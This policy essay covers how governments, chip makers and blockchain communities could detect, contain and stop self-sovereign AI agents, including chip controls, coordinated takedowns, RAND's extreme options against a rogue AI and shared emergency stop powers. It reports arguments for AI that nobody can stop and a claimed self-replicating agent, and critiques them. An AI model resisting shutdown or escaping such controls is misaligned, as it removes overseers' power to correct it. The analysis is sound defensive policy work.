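Having a small number of operators helps only if they can bind everyone else. After the sanctions on Tornado Cash, one firm that assembled about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks was enough to keep the service usable. The validators of the Sui blockchain, by contrast, changed the rules for everyone when they moved a thief's coins. Hu and Rong's argument needs rules like Sui's, which apply to every account on a network. But ERC-8004 and ERC-8183 are optional contracts that run on top of a network, and an agent that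 ignores both can still send and receive money. Hu and Rong write that ERC-8004 makes unidentified action impossible, but this is true only inside its register.

Such a standard would be harder to turn into a rule for a whole network, because validators can verify a signature but cannot tell whether a person or an agent made it. A rule requiring every agent to identify itself would therefore have to apply to every human user too, which would greatly reduce their privacy. It would also give builders a power that no electorate has granted them.

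Networks that rent out computing power can be more selective about what they block. With remote attestation, a network such as Phala could refuse to start any program whose fingerprint is not on an approved list, and approve only agents with a working stop command. The software can check fingerprints by itself, but someone would have to inspect each program before approving it. An agent that needs rented enclaves could not avoid the rule within that network, but the rule would not reach an agent running on a home computer.

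Builders also have reasons not to be strict. The first draft of ERC-8004 required everyone, including customers, to register, and accepted feedback only from customers the agent had authorised. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, dropped the registration requirement for customers, and the version that Xiong and colleagues studied accepted reviews from anyone except the agent's owner or operators. The last change had the advantage of stopping agents from choosing their own critics. Each relaxation also made the register easier to use, but easier to fill with fake reviews. Networks compete for users and fees, so a builder who adds a demanding rule may lose business to one who doesn't. Persuading builders one at a time could therefore fail, even if there are only a few and each would accept the rule if all the others did.

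## What can governments still do, before and after a system spreads?

A law binds every builder in a country at once, so a builder who would accept a strict rule only if competitors did too has less to fear from it. But timing limits what governments can do. Before a model's release, they can deal with a few chip makers and AI companies. While people are running copies, governments have to work through businesses that sell computing power and other services. Once an agent has spread, they may have to find and remove every copy. At any stage, they can also protect the people and computers an agent might attack.

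### Restricting advanced chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so sellers need a licence that officials can refuse. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the rules still allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, one generation behind its Blackwell chips.

Congress was preparing to go further. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that it takes language from three earlier bills, which Faisal had described a few days before:

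- The **AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in foreign data centres.
- The **Chip Security Act** would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The **MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

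None of this was law by 9 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Smuggling weakens existing controls on AI chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips reach countries barred from having them, though nobody knows how many chips do. *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (ABC15, 2026) describes an indictment that accuses a Chinese electronics executive of diverting servers to China for Megaspeed, a company that rents out Nvidia chips. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged three executives in all. *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) puts the value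 of the servers at $2.5 billion. No court has tested these allegations, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smuggling happens.

At the prices Rahman uses for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 61,000 chips with their servers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. If most of the servers reached China, the controls are failing to stop large shipments. But the controls must have some effect, because nobody would risk prison to smuggle chips they could buy openly.

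Chip controls do little to stop someone running an agent on one graphics card, or to stop small training networks. The participants who trained Covenant-72B needed only about 160 data-centre chips between them at any one time. For decentralised AI, the controls matter mainly because they affect the companies that train and publish the strongest open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Their effect on these companies is limited, and the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026. Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Chinese companies have also used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. Learning from another model's answers can save a developer a lot of computing.

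### Checking where the chips are

Officials could catch more smugglers if they knew where exported chips were. CSET considers "ping-based" checks the most practical method, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip returns a signed answer. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × t / 2

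A server can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply to a question. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go there and back, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China, provided the chip's signing key is still secure.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers some 3,250 square kilometres, twice the area of Greater London. This is precise enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not for police to find the house it is in.

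Somebody also has to record where each chip is supposed to be, and CSET recommends making one body responsible for this, even when a chip changes hands several times. It concludes that such a system would have a significant but affordable cost, give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

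The industry has disagreed about whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced, without giving a start date, that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which buy its chips and rent them out, to use its tracking software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the aim is to combat smuggling.

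The bill may be weaker than it sounds. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It gave officials up to a year to impose the requirement and let them choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that inspections need to be unannounced, as they are for nuclear sites, because otherwise smugglers can move the chips beforehand.

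A register of data-centre chips would help officials notice networks like Covenant's, where each participant had at least eight of these chips. It would miss gaming cards, which can run many models and, as Pluralis-8B showed, help train a small one.

### Reporting large training runs

A government that learns of a training run early can ask questions before the model is finished. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in 2025.

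Such thresholds become outdated as training gets more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling by about two thirds a year, developers will be able to match the ability of a 10²⁵-operation model with a twenty-seventh as much compute after three years. That is about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, which is less than Covenant-72B used. A network of volunteers could then train a model as capable as one that had to be reported when the threshold was set, without having to report it.

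Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but the reports would cover more and more universities and small companies whose models posed little danger. Training runs divided between several cloud companies could still escape notice. Reporting therefore works best for companies with reputations to protect and large data centres to inspect. These companies currently train nearly all of the most important models.

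### Testing models before anyone can download them

The last chance to keep a dangerous model from spreading comes just before its developer publishes the weights. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model only on its own servers, perhaps to selected customers, and watches how they use it before deciding whether to publish the weights. If something goes wrong, the developer can block the dangerous use or withdraw the model.

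Testing an open-weight model requires more than testing a chatbot, because users can remove the safeguards and testers have to find out what the model can do without them. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained one to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged safe enough to sell.

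Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In 2025 researchers including members of EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts about biological threats from a small model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training intended to put the knowledge back. This method held up far better than ordinary safeguards, though users could still supply the missing information.

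In late 2026, American law did not require any test before release. A centre in the Commerce Department tests models, but Kornbluh, who favours much stricter rules, notes that companies take part voluntarily and that its budget is about $10 million a year. Besides the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, she describes several proposals:

- Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use.
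- An expert report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommends that state-licensed auditors oversee the largest AI companies continuously.
- Senator Mark Kelly would give federal agencies six months to define levels of hazard and the safeguards that each requires.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models.

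The off-switch proposal works poorly for open-weight models because no developer can switch off downloaded copies. A strict off-switch law would therefore have to exempt them or, in effect, ban companies from publishing powerful open-weight models.

Experts have doubted that strong rules will come soon. In early 2025 the American research organisation RAND asked 24 US specialists to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* found little optimism about most of them, and the specialists became more sceptical over the study's three rounds. They answered before the incidents and elections of 2026, which have made American legislation more likely.

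One country's release rules may delay the spread of an ability by only a few months, until open models from other countries catch up. A longer delay would require China and the United States to restrict similar models at about the same time. China's proposed export controls show that its government is considering restrictions of its own.

### Watching who buys computing power

After a model's release, governments can look for agents that buy their own computing power. Qu and colleagues point out that some sellers of model access and cloud services already take cryptocurrency, so an agent doesn't need a bank account to buy from them. These sellers can see activity that investigators can't, such as a customer's software renting many machines and starting the same program on each without ever involving a human.

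Many honest businesses also buy computing power automatically, so a monitoring system would produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose a million customers buy this way and 100 of them are rogue agents. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest customers would flag 90 agents and about 10,000 honest businesses. Closing all the flagged accounts would do far more harm than good. Asking each flagged customer to name a responsible person would be reasonable, and an agent might find that hard to do.

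Sellers could instead check every customer at the start, as banks do. Kornbluh suggests that governments require this of AI companies. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a narrower American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires foreign data centres to get an American licence if they supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Nvidia now also asks neoclouds who their customers are before it allocates chips to them, although it hasn't published this requirement.

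These checks are designed to catch big Chinese customers. American export rules usually score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 on that scale, so the limit of 12 million points would equal about 760 H100s. The 160 newer chips used at any one time to train Covenant-72B would score about 5.8 million, less than half the limit. The agent that sells fake investments would need only one graphics card.

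To catch small users, governments would have to extend the duty to check customers to everyone who rents out a machine, including individuals on decentralised compute networks. If a network has an operator, the operator could do the checks for them. Even then, someone who bought a computer in a shop and kept it at home would not be checked.

### Giving agents an identity

Agents could carry identifiers without belonging to an A-corp if they signed their requests on behalf of any registered company or person. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests to websites since 2025, so the basic technology works. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't require a separate identity for each agent.

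Identifiers help investigators trace harm to the honest business whose agent caused it, and let a website block one faulty agent without blocking all the others. Criminals will not register their agents accurately, so identifiers will do little to hinder them if most businesses admit visitors without one. But if banks, hosting companies and social networks refuse such visitors, an unregistered agent loses access to much of the economy.

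But a visitor without an identifier may be a person, so a website that blocked unregistered agents would have to make people prove they are human. That would be easier to justify for opening a bank account than for reading a newspaper. A sensible system would require identifiers only when an agent does something that could cause serious harm.

### Removing files and copies

Once a dangerous model is public, a government can ask or order websites to delete it, though this mainly hinders casual users, as it did with pirated music. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. An hour's delay in removing a model may allow thousands more copies.

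Running agents are easier to remove than files, because each copy needs a machine to run on. The takedown of the GameOver Zeus botnet suggests how governments could act against a group of copies. Investigators would first look for anything the copies share, such as a payment address or a model seller, and prepare court orders in several countries. Hosting companies, payment companies and police would then act on the same day, before the copies could replace what they had lost.

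The follow-up to a coordinated removal operation would be as important as its first day. In an earlier example, each copy started 0.20 new copies a day and defenders removed copies at a rate of 0.15, so the population grew by about 5 per cent a day. Suppose an operation removes 950 of 1,000 copies on the first day. If defenders then return to their old rate, the remaining 50 will grow back to 1,000 in about 60 days. If they maintain a rate of 0.25 instead, the 50 will fall to a single copy in about 78 days.

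Early warning would make such an operation much easier. The population in this example doubles every two weeks, so a report that arrives a month late leaves four times as many copies to remove. Kornbluh lists proposals in Congress and California to make AI companies report safety incidents. These proposals would cover agents that escape from those companies, but not agents that someone else builds from an open-weight model.

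Governments may also struggle to identify what is attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a 2025 exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible. RAND identified attribution as a key need because it shapes how other countries respond. A government that mistook a rogue agent for a foreign army might retaliate against the wrong target and lose help it needed.

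### The most extreme options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, considers what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It examines three kinds of action that the country might be able to take alone and at short notice. It excludes cutting the power to a data centre because that would not have global reach.

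The first option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal walls could cut it to a tenth, so data centres might survive better than the electricity grid that everyone relies on. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

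The second is to shut down the internet, which the paper considers doing in three ways:

- **Routes.** The largest network companies could stop telling other networks where to send traffic. Nearly all of them would have to do so together, and most are probably outside the United States.
- **Addresses.** The operators of the 13 root servers, which support the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones, could switch them off. This would be easier to arrange, since nine of the 12 operators have headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI might not need the system.
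- **Cables and exchanges.** Engineers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, however, as well as many private connections, so some traffic would continue.

An internet shutdown would interrupt banking, emergency services, the control of power stations and much else. It would also leave the AI's existing copies running, and people would still have to find and delete them without using the internet to organise the search.

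The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer" programs would look for its copies and delete them. They could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to machines it could break into. But limits strict enough to keep such a program under human control might make it too weak to win, and without those limits it could become a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the other two, though it remains highly speculative.

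The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so prevention is very important, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. Its doubts about existing tools apply to an extreme case, an AI that can survive without human maintainers and has already spread worldwide. Today's agents still depend on people for machines, electricity and usually money, so governments have many smaller measures to try first. Planning would help with these too, because a hosting company that has already agreed what to do can act within hours.

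### Making attacks less likely to succeed

Governments can also reduce the harm an AI does without finding it or knowing who launched it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if hospitals, power stations and other targets could resist even an extremely capable AI, it would matter much less whether the attacker was an escaped system, a criminal's agent or an open-weight model. But no one knows how to protect everything that well.

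Installing software updates promptly is a basic precaution. Suppose a closed model finds a software weakness and open models can exploit it six months later. A hospital that installs updates every three months will be safe by then, while one that takes a year will be exposed for six months. Governments can shorten that exposure by paying for updates in hospitals and small councils, and by requiring software companies to fix known faults quickly.

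Checking people's identities helps against a different kind of attack. An agent that imitates a relative's voice or a company director's emails succeeds only if somebody acts on the message. An employee who calls the director back on a known number before sending money can prevent the fraud, however good the imitation is. A bank can also delay a customer's first large payment to a new recipient, which gives someone buying fake investments time to reconsider. Such checks and delays slow down honest payments too, so banks would probably reserve them for large or unusual ones.

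Governments can make it harder to turn instructions for a biological weapon into a physical germ. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many do this voluntarily, but a company that doesn't could undo much of the benefit, which is a good reason to make screening compulsory. The screening software also needs regular updates. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could evade it. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening applies to every customer, whether their instructions came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

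AI can strengthen defences too. A model that can find a weakness in a program for an attacker can also find and repair it for the program's owner, who has the source code and permission to test it. But the owner has to get the repair to every machine, while an attacker needs only one that is still unprotected. Allen and colleagues argue that safeguards inside models will not be enough as agents gain access to infrastructure, and that the systems around them need their own defences. For example, a payment system can cap each agent's daily spending, which works even if someone has removed the model's safeguards.

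Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Unlike most other policy tools, resilience can be improved after a dangerous model has spread. But it is expensive, never finished and weakest against a single attack that does irreparable damage, so it can't replace controls on the release of the most dangerous models.

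The table brings the levers together. The durations are rough judgements, since nobody has yet tried most of these measures against a self-sovereign agent.

| Lever | Layer it acts on | Likely effect | How long it may last | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Computing and training | Slows | Years, with growing leaks | Chip makers, customs officers, allied governments |
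| Location checks and chip registers | Computing | Slow smuggling | Years, for the chips they cover | Chip makers, data-centre owners, inspectors |
| Reports of large training runs | Training | Prevent nothing alone, but prompt tests | Two or three years before a threshold needs changing | AI and cloud companies |
| Testing and staged release | Model weights | Prevent or delay | Until someone publishes a similar model, perhaps months | Developers in every leading country |
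| Watching automated purchases | Computing | Slows and confines | As long as sellers keep watching | Cloud companies and rental networks |
| Customer checks | Computing and identity | Slow and confine | Years, but less useful as small machines improve | Everyone who rents out computing power |
| Agent identifiers | Identity | Confine | As long as most services require them | Agent developers, websites, payment companies |
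| Removing model files | Model weights | Slows casual users | Days to months | Websites that host models |
| Coordinated takedown | Computing and ownership | Ends a small group of copies, slows a large one | About two months without follow-up, in the example | Police, hosts and payment companies in several countries |
| Global internet shutdown | The network beneath all layers | Slows and confines | Probably days, because of the harm to everyone else | Network companies and many governments |
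| Nuclear pulse | Hardware and electricity | Highly uncertain | Unknown, though damage to power grids could be lasting | One nuclear power, and restraint by the others |
| Programs that hunt a rogue AI | Running copies | Might end it | Unknown | AI companies, governments, owners of affected machines |
| Patching and defensive AI | The targets | Prevent many attacks | Until someone finds the next weakness | Software makers and their users |
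| Verification of people | The targets | Prevents some fraud | Years, with regular changes | Banks, employers, online services |
| DNA screening | The targets | Prevents or slows biological attacks | Years, with regular updates | All companies that sell synthetic DNA |

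## Should anyone be able to stop it, and who would decide?

Most of the measures in the previous section give someone power over other people's computers, money or software. Some builders of decentralised AI think that power is more dangerous than the agents it would stop, and want AI that nobody can switch off.

### The case for AI that nobody can stop

Supporters of AI that nobody can stop point out that a company can close its users' accounts, change its model's answers and read users' conversations, and that a government can order it to do any of these. Suppose a journalist in a dictatorship sets up an agent to publish evidence of official corruption. Officials could threaten the company if the agent runs on a company's cloud, or threaten the journalist if the journalist has a stop command. Neither threat would work if nobody could stop the agent, though officials might still punish the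 journalist.

Supporters also value privacy, which enclaves can provide, and shared ownership. A community can pay for an agent together and agree on its rules, and no founder can later sell the agent or rewrite the rules. Hu and colleagues call this ideal "intelligence as commons".

Many people share the fear of concentrated power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, asked about it in informal Twitter polls described in Import AI (2023). In all nine cases, most respondents would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let a single company, government or international body monopolise it. His respondents aren't typical of the public. A ten-year delay would require somebody with the power to stop AI development, so the polls are better evidence of opposition to monopoly than of support for unstoppable AI.

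Most of the benefits supporters want don't require an unstoppable agent. An enclave can protect privacy even if the program inside has a stop command, because stopping a program doesn't have to reveal its data. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home is protected from a company's decisions and can still switch the model off. Members of a cooperative usually expect to be able to close it. The journalist's agent is the difficult case, because the dictatorship would exploit any power to stop it.

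### What the builders want

To find out why people build such agents, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying them, mostly developers, founders and researchers. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered motives, technical problems and what might go wrong. Hu and colleagues also analysed ten recordings of public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum conference.

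The main motive was trust. One interviewee said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Another explained that if an agent holds the private keys, no human can suddenly sell its coins and leave other investors with the losses. Interviewees also liked being able to check an agent's votes and payments on a public ledger, and the idea that it would keep applying a community's policy as members came and went.

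But the builders had doubts about the models. One developer compared the risk of an agent that nobody can correct to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". The creator of a blockchain social app said that agents had published posts that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. Hu and colleagues describe a dilemma. Making an agent tamper-proof keeps out dishonest people, but also honest people who want to repair it. A stop command lets the honest people in, but restores the human control that the builders wanted to remove.

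Interviewees suggested several compromises, such as human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, or a group that could jointly freeze an agent. One thought that most current agents would stop working anyway if someone cut off their data or their access to a model. Another warned that it is very hard to prove that a stopped agent won't start again.

Hu and colleagues interviewed a small sample and found many of the participants through other participants. Most had a professional interest in the technology, and the study did not include people harmed by an agent. The study is therefore better evidence of why people build these agents than of whether the public wants them. It also found that builders did not foresee many of the problems before launch, which is a good reason to keep some way of correcting an agent.

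### The case against

A mistake costs more if nobody can interrupt it. Suppose a community gives an agent $5 million and tells it to pay out 1,000 grants a day, each worth $50. After a website changes its layout, the agent starts sending half the grants to the wrong accounts. If members can pause it after two days, they lose $50,000. If they can't, the agent takes 100 days to empty the fund, and $2.5 million goes to the wrong accounts.

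Those members at least chose to take the risk, unlike the people an agent defrauds or defames. Supporters can reply that nobody consents to other people's printing presses either, and that no one can recall every copy of a book. But a printed book doesn't change, whereas an agent can keep finding new victims. A court can also order a publisher to stop printing. The agent's deployer has taken that remedy away, and compensation is a poor substitute if the harm continues.

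Much of the trust the builders described also doesn't depend on AI. A simple smart contract can prevent a founder from selling coins, and it applies the same rule every time. A language model's decisions are much less predictable, so giving it the same protection from interference is riskier.

Some prominent supporters of decentralisation oppose unstoppable AI. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that a developer claimed to have built an AI that earned enough to keep running, improved itself and copied itself without a human. Vitalik Buterin replied, "Bro, this is wrong." He argued that AIs are more likely to pursue the wrong aims when human feedback takes longer to reach them, and that the purpose of Ethereum is to free people.

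Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that spreading AI among many people may prevent a dictatorship, but disaster remains a constant risk if attacking is easier than defending. Somebody could then gain permanent power by offering protection, so unstoppable AI could lead to the concentration of power that its supporters want to prevent. Buterin prefers to develop defensive technologies faster, such as secure software and early warning of epidemics, without giving a central authority more power.

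### What control costs

Looking for rogue agents means collecting information about honest people. If everyone who rents out a machine has to record who uses it, a later government could search those records for its critics. Some checks also help honest people. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that owners could use location checks to prove they had not passed their chips to a banned buyer. Designers can reduce the privacy risk by limiting what an inspection reveals. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes inspections that disclose only information the parties agreed on in advance. Confidential data would never leave the building, even encrypted. But this design relies on guards, access controls and physical inspection, so it suits data centres much better than homes.

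Control also concentrates power. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of independent "security blocks" in each AI chip, each of which would check for a digitally signed licence that could not be reused. With so many blocks, the off-switch should be hard to defeat, even by tampering with the chip. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes chips that could enforce almost any rule decision-makers chose, without new hardware and with no practical way to bypass the check. These features would make the chips effective against dangerous AI, but a government that seized control of the licences could use them just as effectively against its opponents.

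Democracies can misuse control points too. In February 2022, the Canadian government invoked emergency powers that let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. In January 2024, long after the protests had ended, a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unreasonably. Governments may also exempt themselves from rules they impose on others. Buterin considers armed forces the most likely cause of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI, but he expects safety laws to exempt them by default.

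Strict controls could also hamper lawful research. Independent researchers need model weights to study how models work and how their safeguards fail. Some experiments also require control over training, such as the one that removed material about biological threats from a model's training data. A large company can get through a long approval process more easily than a university group can.

Exempting small projects would help, but it is hard to decide which projects count as small. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Because that threshold was so high, Buterin rejected the criticism that the bill threatened open-source AI. He later decided that the threshold was the problem, since DeepSeek-V3 had cost only about $6 million to train. A threshold high enough to exempt researchers may therefore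 also exempt a powerful model.

These costs are a reason to keep official controls narrow, but companies could still restrict agents if there were no official controls at all. Tether can already freeze coins, X can suspend accounts and hosting companies can unplug machines. Without public rules, people would have fewer ways to challenge how companies used these powers.

### Who can be trusted with the power?

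In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong set four conditions for governing through rules built into networks. Legitimacy requires a fair process for authorising the rules. Contestability requires a way for people to challenge, change and override them. Transparency requires a readable explanation of what the rules do and what they trade off, because publishing the code isn't enough. Non-domination requires that nobody can use the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others.

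Hu and Rong warn that the people who control these networks and the hardware they run on are often less accountable to the public than regulators are. The same four conditions are a useful test for anyone who can stop an agent.

| Condition | Chip makers | Stablecoin issuers | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy** | Elected governments may set export rules, but nobody votes on a company's own conditions | Stronger when a court orders a freeze than when the company decides alone | Elections can give a government authority at home, but not over people abroad |
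| **Contestability** | Buyers can complain or sue, but have few other suppliers | Owners can go to the company or a court, usually after losing access to their coins | Independent courts can overturn decisions, sometimes years later |
| **Transparency** | Nvidia has not published its demand for customer lists | The ledger shows each freeze, but not always the reason | Laws and sanctions lists are public, but the evidence may be secret |
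| **Non-domination** | At risk if one company holds all the licensing keys | At risk while one company can freeze any wallet | Depends on courts, elections and limits on emergency powers |

None of the three meets every condition. Democratic states with independent courts come closest, but an American court took more than two years to rule against the sanctions on Tornado Cash. A stablecoin issuer that waits for a court order does better than one that acts on its own judgement, though a thief may move the money while the court decides.

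Blockchain developers also struggle to meet the conditions. Crypto Valley Journal's *Vitalik Buterin announces decentralization offensive Ethereum 2026* describes Buterin's "walkaway test", which Ethereum would pass if it could keep running after all its founders and core developers left for good. Passing would reduce those people's power over users. But if nobody could change the network's rules, users couldn't get a bad one corrected. Contestability therefore requires somebody to have the power to change the rules, but that power must be limited to prevent domination.

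### Sharing the power to stop

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong ask whether designers could make infrastructure that resists arbitrary interference but responds to legitimate demands. Software can check whether an order carries the right signatures, but it can't reliably judge whether the order is just. People have to make that judgement, so designers must choose how many of them need to agree, how long their power lasts and who can overrule them.

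Some blockchain organisations already share the power to stop a system. Lido, which pools people's ether, set up a committee of six, any three of whom could pause withdrawals for 11 days. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* explains that the committee could do this only once. Lido's token holders could take many days to vote on a pause, so the committee's pause would give them time to investigate.

The number of people who must agree affects two kinds of error. Suppose each of six members has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly supporting a stop when nothing is wrong, and a 20 per cent chance of being unavailable in a real emergency. If they act independently, the results are:

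| Members needed to stop the system | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of failing to stop in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47 per cent | Under 0.01 per cent |
| Three | 1.6 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| Six | One in a million | 74 per cent |

Letting one member act makes sense when a mistaken stop does little harm. For example, any single guardian can halt new deposits into Lido. Requiring all six would prevent nearly all abuse but would fail in most emergencies. Three is a reasonable compromise here, but only if the members are independent. If they all live in one country, its government could pressure them all at once.

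Buterin suggests a much larger version for industrial AI chips, as a last resort. Each week, three international bodies, at least one without military ties, would have to sign a message allowing the chips to keep running. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt an army or a favoured company. If an AI became dangerous, the aim would be to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

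Any one of the three bodies could stop all the chips by withholding its signature. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly failing to sign in a given week, the chance of a mistaken stop within a year would be 14 per cent. A stop would also interrupt harmless work, but agents on home computers would keep running. Buterin exempts consumer hardware to avoid putting off-switches in everyone's laptops. He regards the scheme as temporary, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what requires a supercomputer today.

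Time limits make it harder for emergency powers to become permanent. ENS, which gives blockchain addresses readable names, has a council of eight. Any four members can cancel a malicious proposal, but they cannot propose anything themselves. Their power was due to expire in July 2026, when anyone could have triggered its permanent removal. According to ENS's *Renewal of the Security Council*, the organisation instead voted to extend the power for two years and adopt a new contract that makes later extensions easier.

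Lido deliberately made its committee's power to pause contracts awkward to renew, to push members towards a permanent solution. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* reports that nobody used the power in three years. The power that replaced it has no expiry date, though each pause is still temporary and a committee can pause a given contract only once without a new vote. An expiry date therefore forces people to reconsider a power, but they may well decide to keep it. It also creates a risk that the power will lapse just before an emergency.

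Allowing appeals lets people act quickly and settle the dispute later. In April 2026 the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, froze 30,766 ether that a thief had taken from the KelpDAO project. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) says that the council briefly changed a contract's code, moved the coins and restored the original code. Releasing the coins requires a further decision by Arbitrum's wider governance. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) valued them at about $71.2 million and reported that the council had acted on information from law enforcement about the thief's identity. Separating the freeze from the final decision gives a wrongly accused owner a chance to object, but the owner goes without the money in the meantime.

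Designers could combine these methods for AI agents. Three of six keyholders in different countries might be able to pause an agent for 11 days while preserving its memory and money. The agent would then restart automatically unless an independent panel extended the pause after hearing from the deployer and anyone the agent had harmed. The journalist would lose the guarantee that nobody could silence the agent, because a dictatorship might win over three keyholders. The public would accept some risk that a dangerous agent would restart before the panel acted. Criminals would leave the mechanism out unless the networks or machines they needed blocked agents without it.
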